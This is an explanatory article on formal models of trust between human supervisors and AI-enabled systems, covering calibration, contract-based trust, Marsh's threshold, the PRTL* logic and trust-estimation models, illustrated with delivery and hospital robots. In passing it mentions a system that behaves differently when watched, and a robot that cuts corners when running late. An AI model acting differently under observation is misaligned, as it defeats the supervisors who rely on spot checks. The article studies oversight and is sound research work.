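# Formal models of trust between humans and AI-enabled systems, and their use in scaling oversight

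## Why would trust help one person oversee many AI systems?

A formal model of trust describes mathematically how a person's trust in a machine changes with experience, and how that trust affects what the person does. Research on the subject took shape in the 1980s around computer decision aids and industrial control rooms. The same ideas now apply to AI-enabled systems ("systems" for short): robots, vehicles, decision aids and software agents whose behaviour depends on AI. They are appealing largely because a supervisor, the person responsible for overseeing one or more systems, has no more time when there are more systems to oversee.

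Suppose one supervisor oversees 40 agents, and each agent takes 15 consequential actions an hour, for a total of 600. If a careful review takes 2 minutes, she can review at most 30 actions an hour, or 5%, even working without pause. The other 570 go ahead unchecked. Reviewing everything would take twenty people, or reviews of six seconds each. With *N* agents, *a* actions per agent per hour and *t* minutes per review, the share one person can review is 60 / (*N* × *a* × *t*), so doubling the number of agents halves the share. Review time therefore limits the fan-out, the number of systems one supervisor can handle at once.

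The supervisor needs some way to choose which 95% of actions go unchecked, and that choice greatly affects how many harmful actions are caught. Suppose that 1% of actions are harmful, which makes six an hour, and that a review always catches a harmful action. Thirty reviews spread at random will catch 0.3 of the six on average. Now suppose that four of the 40 agents commit all six. Those four take 60 actions an hour in total, so thirty reviews of their actions will catch three on average, ten times as many. A supervisor who worries about the wrong agents and never reviews those four will catch none.

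The proposal is to use trust to decide how much to check each agent. If a supervisor can quantify her trust in each agent and keep that measure accurate, she can check little where trust is high and spend the time she saves where it is low. People already treat each other this way. In their research review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". Users of software agents make a crude version of the same choice when they switch on auto-approval, a setting that lets an agent act without asking for permission each time.

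Early evidence suggests that people use trust to decide where to direct their attention, even without a formal model of it. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) ran two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated industrial process. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they distrusted it, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Muir and Moray concluded that trust ratings could help to predict and improve the division of work between person and machine. Their results also give a reason not to rely on operators' unaided feelings of trust, because any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that did not affect overall system performance, and with a few exceptions trust changed very little with experience.

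### The vocabulary, and a fleet of delivery robots

For example, the 40 agents could be delivery robots that carry parcels along pavements, and the consequential action could be crossing a road. Each robot reaches a road every four minutes. The supervisor can look through its cameras before it crosses or let it cross unwatched.

Her *trust* in a robot is her belief that it will do what she expects of it in a situation where she stands to lose if it does not. The last condition does some work. If the robot crosses an empty test yard with an empty box, she may well expect it to succeed, but nothing hangs on the outcome and the question of trust hardly arises. Lee and See's own definition has the same two parts: an expectation that the agent will help a person reach a goal, and uncertainty and vulnerability on the person's side. (Where the expectation takes the form of an explicit undertaking,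 some writers speak of contractual trust.)

The robot's *trustworthiness* is its actual disposition to do what she expects, whatever anyone believes about it. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, stresses that people often confuse this with trust, and lists seven attributes that a researcher could in principle measure. Five describe the machine: its statistical reliability, its usefulness, its robustness when the task varies, how understandable it is, and whether it signals what it will do next. The other two, familiarity with the machine and dependence on it, describe the user.

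*Reliance* is observable behaviour. The supervisor relies on a robot when she accepts its judgement that the road is clear, or leaves the crossing unchecked.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches a system's trustworthiness for the task and conditions at hand. Suppose a robot crosses safely 98 times in 100 in dry daylight. A supervisor who estimates that rate at 98% has calibrated trust in the robot. An estimate of 80% reflects *undertrust* (which Lee and See call distrust), and an estimate of 99.9% reflects *overtrust*. The overestimate is smaller in percentage points than the underestimate, but it leads the supervisor to expect 1 failure in 1,000 crossings when there will be about 20.

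Calibration on average is not enough to direct a supervisor's attention. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the robots' true success rates run from 80% to 99.9% but the supervisor's trust in them runs only from 93% to 95%, she may be right about the fleet as a whole and still have almost no guide to which robot she should watch. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A robot may handle kerbs well and junctions badly, or cross well at noon and poorly in rain at dusk, and a single trust figure for the robot hides these differences. Conditions also change after the supervisor has made up her mind. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that appropriate reliance takes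 both a sound first impression and continual recalibration as a system's performance fluctuates.

### Four combinations and their costs

If trust and trustworthiness are each simply high or low, there are four cases.

| Supervisor's trust | Robot's trustworthiness | What happens | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Calibrated trust: the robot crosses unwatched | Little, though the supervisor misses the rare failure |
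| High | Low | Overtrust: the robot crosses unwatched | Accidents that a review would have prevented |
| Low | High | Undertrust: the supervisor checks crossings that were safe anyway | Delay, and reviews that other robots needed |
| Low | Low | Calibrated trust: the supervisor checks most crossings | A large share of her attention, for a robot that saves little labour |

Lee and See give two examples of overtrust. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of undertrust, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits the mills might have gained. Undertrust can also reduce safety. *The more you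 know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes drivers who distrust an automated vehicle and keep driving manually when the automation could, overall, have driven more efficiently and safely.

Undertrust is harder to defend in a fleet than with a single machine, where it often looks prudent. The supervisor has a fixed number of reviews, so checking a sound robot leaves fewer for the bad ones. In the invented example, she caught three harmful actions an hour by using all thirty reviews on the four bad robots. If she worries about the sound robots and uses half of her reviews on them, she catches only 1.5 an hour, and the number she misses rises from three to 4.5.

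The two calibrated cases also have drawbacks. A robot that the supervisor rightly distrusts may take up so much of her time that she would do better to stop using it. She rarely reviews a robot that she rightly trusts, so she gets little new evidence about it and may be late to notice if a software update makes it worse.

### Where the ideas came from

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the subject back to the decision aids of the early 1980s, whose users tended to accept advice even when it was clearly wrong. In 1987, Muir proposed a theoretical model of how trust between people and machines develops. She aimed to calibrate users' trust in decision aids rather than raise it. Her experiments with Moray tested a later version of the model.

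Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and automation*, described four ways people deal with automation, three of which are mistakes. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with the remaining tasks.

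Parasuraman and Riley observe that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often arise because designers ignore the base rate, meaning how common the dangerous condition is. In the earlier example, six of the 600 crossings each hour are dangerous. Suppose the robots have an alarm that goes off for 95% of dangerous crossings and 5% of safe ones. In an average hour it will go off for 5.7 dangerous crossings and 29.7 safe ones. About five alarms in six are false, and the total of about 35 exceeds the thirty reviews the supervisor can manage. She will probably come to distrust the alarm and start ignoring it, even though it classifies 95% of crossings correctly.

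The category of abuse illustrates a limit of the proposal. If a company assigns one person forty robots just because it owns forty, calibrated trust will help her choose which reviews to do, but it won't enable her to do enough of them.

Seven years later Lee and See synthesized this research. They argued that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex to understand completely in practice, and when the situation calls for adaptive behaviour that no procedure covers. They identified three bases for trust. *Performance* is what the machine does and has done. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether it is now being used as they intended. Drawing on research about trust between people, they suggested that trust with several bases is more robust than trust with one, and that trust based only on reliable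 performance is comparatively fragile. A robot's track record, its observed successes and failures on past tasks, is evidence of performance, but it supports only inferences about process and purpose. For example, five hundred safe crossings in dry weather do not establish how the robot detects cars, or whether the method will work in snow.

### Belief, behaviour and performance

The supervisor's beliefs, her behaviour and the robots' behaviour are separate things, but the literature has confused them almost from the start. Mehrotra and colleagues describe two studies from 1994 that used the term "trust calibration" differently. Bauhs and Cooke used it for the relation between a user's *reliance*, which is a behaviour, and a system's reliability. Lee and Moray used it for the match between a person's *trust*, which is a belief, and the automation's capability.

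People's trust in a system and their use of it can go together, but it would be a mistake to infer one from the other without checking. When Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system, the users' confidence in its reliability became better calibrated, but their willingness to take its advice changed little. Muir and Moray, by contrast, found a high positive correlation between trust and use.

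Lee and See explain the gap using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude. A model that represents trust by one number combines beliefs and attitudes, which does little harm as long as it keeps behaviour separate. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time all affect the later steps, from intentions to behaviour. A supervisor may leave a robot unwatched because she trusts it, or because she is busy with another robot that has stopped in the middle of a road. She may check every crossing because she distrusts the robots, or because her employer requires the checks.

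Performance needs to be interpreted with the same care. Suppose a log shows a hundred safe crossings, but the supervisor stopped the robot at the kerb ten other times. The log reflects how the robot and supervisor performed together. It is weaker evidence of what the robot would do alone, which the supervisor needs to know before she stops watching.

A trusting temperament also does not reliably mean poor oversight. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. A single result is weak evidence, and Lee and See call this one unexpected, but it counts against using a trust questionnaire instead of measuring monitoring.

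Loose definitions make all this worse. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) examined 23 empirical studies and found that only seven defined trust. Eight more discussed the concept without defining it, and the other eight did neither.

### Trust in the other direction

A system may also need to estimate how far to rely on its supervisor. For example, a robot at the kerb might put the chance that a crossing is unsafe at 10% and ask for approval. An attentive supervisor approves 95% of safe crossings and only 5% of unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, her approval lowers the chance of danger to (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95), or about 0.6%. Approval from a tired supervisor who approves everything leaves it at 10%. The robot receives the same signal in both cases, so without some model of the supervisor, it cannot tell whether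 she assessed the crossing or approved it automatically.

Sheridan proposes that automation could build such a model from its past interactions with a user, as a set of conditional probabilities for what that user will do in given circumstances. For example, a car whose driver often lets the tank run nearly empty could switch on the fuel warning sooner, and a flight computer that receives a command it can't interpret could ask whether the pilot meant a particular waypoint. *Aiding Human Reliance Decision Making Using Computational Models of Trust* extends this idea to a decision aid that, during a pattern-recognition task, estimates how well the operator and the aid itself each decide whom to rely on.

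Sheridan's paper is conceptual and presents no data. He leaves open what the machine should record about a person, and whether it should explain itself when it restricts what that person can do. He also suggests that two parties, each with a model of the other, might be best described as players in a formal game. The payoffs could reward cooperation, or they could form a prisoner's dilemma, in which one side gains by exploiting the other's trust.

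## How can trust be defined formally?

A formal model of trust has to specify what the supervisor believes about a robot, how strongly she believes it, and how that belief affects what she does. Suppose one of the delivery robots moves to a hospital, where it has to cross a busy corridor to reach the pharmacy. The supervisor can watch through its cameras and stop it if necessary, or let it cross alone. Researchers have described choices like hers as trust in a contract, as the decision of an agent with goals and beliefs, and as formulas in a logic that software can check in some cases.

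### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust using the same two elements as Lee and See, expectation and vulnerability, but ties the expectation to a *contract*, a particular behaviour that the user expects of the system. The supervisor trusts the robot with a contract if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts being vulnerable to its actions.

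They argue that any discussion of trust in AI has to state the contract. "Touch nobody", "give way to beds and wheelchairs" and "arrive within three minutes" are different contracts, and the supervisor may trust the robot to keep only the last. The contract includes the context, so the supervisor may trust the robot at three in the morning but not during visiting hours.

Because trust requires something to be at stake, Jacovi and colleagues hold that experiments that only ask people whether they trust a system on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness. They also distinguish distrust from the absence of trust. A supervisor who distrusts the robot believes it may break the contract and so watches it, while one who has never heard of the robot has no belief either way.

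A precise contract can distinguish between systems that have the same overall success rate. Suppose two robots each fail to give way on one crossing in ten. One fails at random, and the other only when a trolley approaches from the left. Once the supervisor knows this pattern, she can let the second robot cross unsupervised whenever no trolley is coming from the left. Jacovi and colleagues make the same point with two classifiers that are each right half the time, one at random and the other in a pattern that an explanation reveals.

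### Testing whether trust is warranted

On this account, trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the supervisor's trust would change under an intervention, real or hypothetical, that changes the robot's ability to keep the contract and leaves everything else alone. Let *W* be the robot's trustworthiness and *T* the supervisor's trust. In the notation of causal inference, do(*W* = *w*) means setting *W* to *w* by intervention, and *T* is warranted if its value under do(*W* = high) differs from its value under do(*W* = low).

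Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the test with a well-designed interface. A developer with a large budget tends to produce both a good interface and a good model, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If the supervisor trusts the robot because its dashboard looks professional, damaging its obstacle detector will not change her trust, so that trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues cite a medical case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

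Trust can be calibrated without being warranted, though some writers treat the two terms as synonyms. Suppose the robot crosses safely 98 times in 100, and the supervisor believes this because she read it in the manufacturer's brochure. Her trust is calibrated for now, but it is unwarranted because a worse robot would have come with the same brochure. As Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge, unwarranted trust in a trustworthy system does no immediate harm, because the system does what it is trusted to do. The harm comes if a software update makes the robot less safe, because nothing prompts her to start watching it again.

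The test is easy to pass, however, because it requires only that changing trustworthiness could in theory change trust, by any amount and after any delay. For example, a supervisor would pass even if their trust would fall only after the robot had injured a patient.

Warranted trust can be *intrinsic*, caused by the system's reasoning, or *extrinsic*, caused by its behaviour. The supervisor gains intrinsic trust only if she understands how the robot actually decides and its method matches her own idea of a good one. For example, she might learn that it waits until nobody is moving within two metres of its path, as she would. An explanation alone does not guarantee intrinsic trust, because a layperson who does not know what good reasoning looks like in a specialised task gains none even from a very simple model.

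Extrinsic trust amounts to trust in an evaluation. It can rest on an expert's opinion, records from actual use, or a test set. For the corridor, these might be a hospital engineer's approval, a log of past crossings, and staged trials with beds and running children. The log reflects real conditions, but nobody controls which situations it contains. Staged trials can target one contract, such as giving way to wheelchairs, but their mix of situations will differ from the corridor's. Either kind of data is good evidence only if the records are accurate, conditions don't change much, and the score measures the contract itself. For example, a log that counts every arrival at the pharmacy as a success is poor evidence of whether anyone had to jump out of the way.

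### Trust as a decision

The contract account does not include a rule for when the supervisor should let the robot go. Stephen Marsh proposed one in his 1994 doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, which he wrote with artificial agents in mind. An agent has a *general trust* in another, on a scale from −1 to just under 1. For a particular situation it computes

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

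and compares the result with a cooperation threshold:

threshold = perceived risk × importance / (perceived competence + general trust)

The agent cooperates if situational trust reaches the threshold. Suppose the supervisor rates the utility of an unwatched crossing at 0.8, its importance at 0.5, her general trust in the robot at 0.7, the robot's competence at 0.8 and the risk at 0.6. Situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the threshold is 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.20, so she lets the robot cross unwatched. During visiting hours she raises her estimate of the risk to 0.9. The threshold is then 0.30, which is above her situational trust, so she watches the robot cross.

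Importance appears on both sides and cancels. As long as importance is positive and competence and general trust add up to more than zero, the rule reduces to utility × general trust × (competence + general trust) ≥ risk. With these numbers the left side is 0.84, and the supervisor lets the robot cross at any risk up to that figure, however important the delivery is. The scales are a bigger difficulty. Nothing in the formula determines what a utility of 0.8 or a risk of 0.6 means, so the answer depends on ratings that somebody has to choose. (Thresholds derived from the actual costs of failure and of checking avoid this.)

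Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone distinguished the beliefs that Marsh had reduced to numbers. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) summarises their theory, in which trust is a mental attitude relative to a goal and is the basis for delegating a task. *Competence* trust is the belief that the other agent can do the task, and *disposition* trust is the belief that it is willing to. *Dependence* is the belief that one needs the other agent (strong dependence) or would at least do better by relying on it (weak dependence).

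In the corridor, the supervisor may believe that the robot can detect people and stop, but doubt that it will wait for them when it is running late. Separating competence from disposition is useful because doubts about competence call for a better sensor, while doubts about disposition call for a less demanding schedule. Dependence takes into account the supervisor's alternatives, which Marsh's threshold does not. If no porter is free and a patient needs the medicine, she may delegate to a robot that she only partly trusts.

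### Trust in a logic that software can check

Castelfranchi and Falcone stated their theory informally. Other researchers later expressed it in modal logic, the logic of notions such as belief and obligation, but according to Huang and colleagues, none of those versions was quantitative or dealt with automatic verification. Huang and colleagues' own version is a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. A procedure called *model checking* determines whether such a statement is true of a mathematical model of the system.

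The model is a game in which several agents act and chance helps to determine what happens next. Each agent has goals and one current intention, and each intention corresponds to a strategy for choosing actions. Agents cannot observe everything, and in particular they cannot generally see each other's goals and intentions. Each one therefore assigns probabilities to the histories that fit its observations, and updates them by Bayes' rule. The logic, PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), has these operators for an agent A, an agent B and a statement *ψ* about the future, written here on one line instead of with subscripts and superscripts:

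| Operator | Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | B(A, ≥*q*) *ψ* | A believes *ψ* with probability at least *q* |
| Competence trust | CT(A, B, ≥*q*) *ψ* | A trusts, to degree *q* or more, that B is able to bring about *ψ* |
| Disposition trust | DT(A, B, ≥*q*) *ψ* | A trusts, to degree *q* or more, that B is willing to bring about *ψ* |
| Strong dependence | ST(A, B, ≥*q*) *ψ* | In A's view, B's intention can determine whether *ψ* has probability *q* or more |
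| Weak dependence | WT(A, B, ≥) *ψ* | A expects B's intentions to give at least as good a chance of *ψ* as any of her own |

Both kinds of trust are averages over the histories *h* that A considers possible, weighted by her beliefs. In simplified form:

competence trust = Σ belief(*h*) × max Pr(*ψ* | *h*, *x*), over every intention *x* open to B

disposition trust = Σ belief(*h*) × min Pr(*ψ* | *h*, *x*), over the intentions *x* that B might actually adopt

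Competence trust uses B's best option, and disposition trust uses the worst option B might actually choose. Suppose the robot can wait for a gap, which gets it across safely 99% of the time, or push through, which succeeds 70% of the time. It waits when it is on schedule and pushes through when it is late. The supervisor cannot see its schedule and estimates a 20% chance that it is late. The robot can always wait, so her competence trust is 0.99. Her disposition trust is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.932. If the hospital requires 0.95, her competence trust meets the threshold but her disposition trust does not.

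With S for the supervisor, R for the robot, P for probability and ◇ for "eventually", one formula she might check is

P(≥0.9) ◇ DT(S, R, ≥0.95) ◇ *safe*

The formula means that, with probability at least 0.9, her trust that the robot is willing to complete a safe crossing will at some point be 0.95 or higher.

Huang and colleagues use an investment game as an example. Alice can give Bob $10, which he adds to his own $5 and turns into $40. He then either splits the money equally or keeps it all. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be a long-term investor, who will share, or an opportunist, who will not. Her competence trust that he will share is 1, because he is certainly able to, and her disposition trust is 1/2. Her *belief* that he will share is only 3/8, because she wrongly thinks that even an investor shares just three times in four.

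The gap between 1/2 and 3/8 is awkward for a theory of trust. Disposition trust depends on the intentions Bob might actually adopt, which Alice cannot see, so it mixes her belief with a fact about him. Huang and colleagues concede that a definition based on Alice's expectations might be more natural, but keep theirs as a simplification. In the terms used here, their disposition operator measures something between trust and trustworthiness.

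### What the software can settle

Model checking for the full logic is undecidable even with one agent, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every model and every formula. The proof relies on an older result about probabilistic automata, machines that read a string of symbols and move between states at random. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether some string leads it to an accepting state with at least a given probability. Huang and colleagues construct a system in which an agent sees only the symbols, so its belief that the machine is in an accepting state equals the probability that the string has led it there. A procedure that could always determine whether the agent's belief ever reaches, say, 0.95 would therefore also solve the automata problem, so no such procedure exists. Working out how agents' goals and intentions follow from their beliefs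 is also undecidable.

Restricted versions are decidable:

- *BPRTL\** covers a bounded number of steps and excludes "always" and "until". An algorithm can check it in exponential time, and the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory (in technical terms, PSPACE-hard).
- *PRTL₁\** allows "always" and "until", but it covers one agent's beliefs and trust, without nesting and outside any probability operator. It also restricts how those beliefs may evolve. It is PSPACE-complete.
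- *PQRTL₁\** runs in polynomial time. It allows trust inside a probability operator, but only complete trust, of degree 1, in a condition that stays true once it becomes true.

The corridor formula above fits none of them because it has no time limit, places trust inside a probability operator, and requires trust of 0.95 instead of 1. The supervisor could bring it within the bounded fragment by limiting it to, say, the next fifty steps, which is probably enough for a crossing. Huang and colleagues considered this fragment the most practical basis for a model checker, which they had not yet built. They also observe that the problem would be decidable if agents forgot sufficiently old events, as human supervisors do.

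A more practical obstacle is that someone has to write the model. An engineer can list the modes of a robot that follows hand-written rules, but it is far from clear which intentions to list for a software agent that runs on a large neural network.

### When both sides change

In PRTL*, beliefs change with each observation, while the rules of the game stay fixed. But a real robot's sensors age, and engineers repair it and update its software. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats trust, trustworthiness and calibration as changing over time, and defines each for a user *u*, a system *s* and a scenario *r*. Trust and calibrated trust mean much the same as before, and a system is trustworthy in a scenario if it satisfies the user's requirements there.

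If we add time *t*, we can write trust as *T*(*u*, *s*, *r*, *t*) and trustworthiness as *W*(*u*, *s*, *r*, *t*), and track the gap *T* − *W*. Suppose both are 0.98 in January, and by June a worn sensor has lowered *W* to 0.90. If the supervisor hasn't noticed, her trust is still 0.98, which is now 0.08 too high.

The definition of trustworthiness is binary, because the robot either satisfies the requirements or does not. Calibration, however, means that trust matches the *level* of trustworthiness, so computing a gap between them requires a graded measure, such as the share of crossings that meet the requirements. The condition for calibrated trust in a whole system is also very strict, since trust must be calibrated for all users and all scenarios.

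Liebherr and colleagues list several ways to assess calibration. Researchers most often compare people's trust in more and less trustworthy systems, but people may trust the better system more and still overtrust both. Researchers can also measure how much trust changes as trustworthiness changes, which is close to the intervention test of Jacovi and colleagues, or compare what people do with what an ideal user would do.

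Calibrated trust has no standard definition to measure against. Wischnewski et al. (2023) define it as a match between *perceived* and actual trustworthiness. The user's side of the comparison is therefore a judgement about the system, which makes *T* and *W* at least quantities of the same kind. Because researchers define and measure calibration in so many ways, *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) sets the concept aside and studies how accurately people assess trustworthiness.

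### Trust or mere reliance?

Some philosophers object that all these definitions describe reliance rather than trust. Sanford Goldberg defines relying on something as acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing, as people do with seat belts and heating systems. Most philosophers think trust requires something more, and many of them think it lies in the trusted party's motives. Annette Baier thought it was goodwill.

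*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out an argument that AI systems cannot be trustworthy. On this argument, only something with the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations can be trustworthy, and AI systems have none of these. They cannot be untrustworthy either, because the concept does not apply to them. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that worked on the European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" for this reason.

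Other accounts, by contrast, treat trust as a rational estimate of what the other party will do. They apply easily to machines, but they make it hard to explain how trust differs from reliance. Ferrario and colleagues distinguish the two by monitoring. At first, a doctor relies on a medical AI while she keeps updating her beliefs about its performance. She trusts it once she relies on it without gathering more information. This definition fits auto-approval fairly well, but it has an odd implication for oversight, which is that a supervisor who lets the robot cross alone 95 times in 100 and deliberately spot-checks the other five would not count as trusting it, however confident she was.

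Zanotti and colleagues reject both positions. They propose treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a common core, and reserving "trustworthy AI" for the ethically relevant choices in a system's design and use. For example, two robots might have equal collision rates, but only one might have designers who chose to make it wait for slow patients even when this puts it behind schedule.

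The dispute matters in practice when something unforeseen happens. A porter with goodwill will try not to hurt anyone, even in a situation he has never faced, but someone who merely relies on a robot can only extrapolate from its record and design. If the critics are right, the supervisor cannot count on goodwill and needs evidence for each new kind of situation.

Most of the mathematics still applies if people can only rely on machines and cannot trust them. The definitions of Liebherr and colleagues don't involve motives, so only the word "trust" would need to change. Marsh's threshold works equally well with an estimate of reliability in place of general trust. The intervention test becomes a test of warranted reliance. Jacovi and colleagues already come close to this view, since they reserve "trust" for machines to which the user attributes intent and allow that trust in other automation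 may count as reliance. They also take the word "contract" to imply an obligation on the developer, who is a person and can betray someone.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's disposition trust is the hardest to defend, because it is literally a belief about willingness. The PRTL* version is easier to defend because an intention there is only a label for a strategy, so "willing to wait" can mean "running the software that waits". The distinction between what a system can do and what it will do is still useful on that reading, especially for a system that behaves differently when someone is watching.

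### What each definition lets one compute or prove

| Definition | What one has to supply | What one gets |
|---|---|---|
| Contract (Jacovi and colleagues) | A stated contract, and a way to vary the system's ability to keep it | An experiment on whether trustworthiness causes trust |
| Cooperation threshold (Marsh) | Ratings of utility, risk, competence and general trust | A yes-or-no decision for each crossing |
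| Delegation (Castelfranchi and Falcone) | Beliefs about ability, willingness and need | Reasons to delegate or refuse, without a calculation |
| PRTL* (Huang and colleagues) | A full model of the agents, their goals and their beliefs | Degrees of trust and, in the decidable fragments, proofs about how trust will develop |
| Dynamic calibration (Liebherr and colleagues) | Requirements for each scenario, and repeated measurements of trust and trustworthiness | The size and direction of the gap over time |

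Only PRTL* offers proofs, and they apply only to the model. If the engineer who wrote the model left out the robot's tendency to push through when late, the software will correctly prove that the supervisor can trust the modeled robot, but the proof won't account for that behavior in the real one. The experiment and the repeated measurements use the real robot, so they can expose such a mistake, but only under the conditions that someone thought to test.

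## How is a person's trust estimated and predicted?

Tracking the gap between trust and trustworthiness requires a numerical estimate of the supervisor's trust. The simplest way to get one is to ask her, but rating the hospital robot after every crossing would use up the attention that the ratings were meant to save. Researchers have built models that instead estimate her trust from events a computer can log, such as whether the robot succeeded and whether she stopped it. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) group trust with workload and boredom as hidden states of an operator, which are difficult to define precisely or measure directly but have proved useful in engineering. A robot can also use a trust estimate to plan its actions. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), for example, a robot clears plastic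 bottles from a table before it attempts the riskier wine glass.

Nobody can check an estimate against the hidden state itself. Researchers check it against people's own ratings, so in practice most of these models predict the rating a person would give if someone asked. (What the ratings are worth is a separate question.)

### Trust as a time series

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray modelled trust as a time series, in which each value depends partly on the one before. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and chose between automatic and manual control. In the first, a fault affected operators' trust over several trials.

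Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe Lee and Moray's model as one that calculates present trust from previous trust, task performance and the occurrence of failures. With one earlier step of each, it has the form

trust now = *a* × trust before + *b* × performance now + *c* × performance before + *d* × fault now + *e* × fault before

The modeller estimates the coefficients by regression. Suppose that *a* is 0.8, that *e* is zero, and that a fault immediately lowers the supervisor's trust by 0.20. If performance is otherwise unaffected, her trust will be 0.16 lower after the next crossing than it would have been without the fault, 0.13 lower after the second and 0.10 lower after the third. The effect of past experience shrinks by a fifth with each crossing.

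Lee also used a model of this type, called an autoregressive moving average vector (ARMAV) model, to explain operators' behaviour. The model needed self-confidence as well as trust, because an operator who trusts a controller may still take over if she is more confident in her own skill. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. These percentages measure how closely the model fits the behaviour of operators whose ratings are already known, which is easier than forecasting the behaviour of someone new. In a later experiment, the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

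### Reading trust from interventions

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's 2015 model OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model) uses a supervisor's behaviour as evidence of her trust. It is a dynamic Bayesian network that represents her trust at each moment as a probability distribution. It describes how her trust changes from one moment to the next and how her behaviour depends on it.

In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) fitted the model to data from 21 robotics researchers. Each researcher supervised a simulated drone that used its camera to follow roads, forest paths and coastlines. They could take over the steering at any time by pushing a stick. They pressed buttons to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rated their trust on a continuous scale after each one-minute session.

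For every three-second window, OPTIMo first predicts trust from the drone's performance *p*, which is 1 when the tracking software works and 0 when it fails:

expected trust now = trust before + *w*₀ + *w*₁ × *p* now + *w*₂ × (*p* now − *p* before)

It then corrects the prediction by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the levels of trust that best explain what the supervisor did. The probability that she intervenes is

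*S*(*v*₀ + *v*₁ × trust + *v*₂ × change in trust + *v*₃ × outside cause)

where *S* is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The last term covers interventions that have nothing to do with trust, such as steering the drone towards a new target. The computer finds the weights separately for each person by repeating two steps: it estimates the most likely course of that person's trust under the current weights, then adjusts the weights to suit it.

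For example, one participant's fitted weights were *w*₀ = −0.0089, *w*₁ = 0.0153 and *w*₂ = 0.0029, so three seconds of steady good tracking raised expected trust by 0.0064. The first three seconds of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds by 0.0089. For interventions, the first two weights were 131.2 and −157.1. When trust is steady and there is no outside cause, the chance of an intervention is therefore 99.6% at a trust of 0.80 and about 9% at 0.85. So a single push of the stick is strong evidence that this person's trust is below about 0.84.

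The same inference would be risky if applied to someone who oversees forty robots. Xu's participants watched one drone, and they lost points if it strayed too far for too long. If a supervisor of forty robots failed to stop one because she was dealing with another, the model would count that as trust. To avoid this mistake, it would need a record of what she was looking at.

Xu trained each person's model on five sessions and tested it on the next five. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the model updated once per session, and 0.16 when it updated every three seconds. Versions of ARMAV fitted to each person had much larger errors, 0.27 and 0.32. A single version fitted to everyone had an error of 0.14, but it used a measure of performance that a robot would not normally have.

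OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings of only a third of the participants. The average correlation among those participants was about 0.9, but it could hardly have been low. With five test ratings per person, a correlation must be at least about 0.8 to pass the two-sided test at the 10% level that Xu used. A model can also achieve a small error by learning that a person usually gives ratings near 0.7, which is little help in detecting when that person's trust has dropped.

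### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang's own model requires less information. It represents trust by a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters. Here, α stands for accumulated good experience and β for accumulated bad experience. Expected trust is α / (α + β). Each success adds a fixed weight *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight *w*_f to β. The model describes a person with four numbers: the starting values of α and β, and the two weights.

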